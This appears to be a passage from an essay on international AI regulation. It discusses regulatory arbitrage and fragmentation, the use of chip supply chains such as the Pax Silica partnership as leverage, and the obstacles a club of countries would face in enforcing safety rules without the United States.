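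Costlier rules, such as mandatory safeguards or limits on training, need some way to bind those unwilling to accept them. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe regulation as a game in which governments regulate, companies comply or move the regulated activity abroad, and governments respond by extending their laws beyond their borders. Such moves are easy for digital products. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and still offered the service to Europeans. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", perhaps within clubs of similar countries. They expect neither full harmonisation nor a Brussels effect, because governments see too much at stake to let another country set the rules.

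Such a club would have the most leverage through computer chips. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on chip and mineral supply chains that had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the EU. It plans a system for verifying shipments, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs. Records from that system could help a club withhold chips from countries without safety rules. But the partnership exists to secure supplies and promote growth, and the US government opposes binding rules for frontier AI.

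A club of countries could start without the United States, perhaps with the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. To enforce its standards, it would have to shut out most of the best models, which its companies and hospitals want to use, and risk tariffs like those the United States threatened over shipping emissions. If it exempted American models to avoid this, its rules would not cover most of the developers they were meant for.
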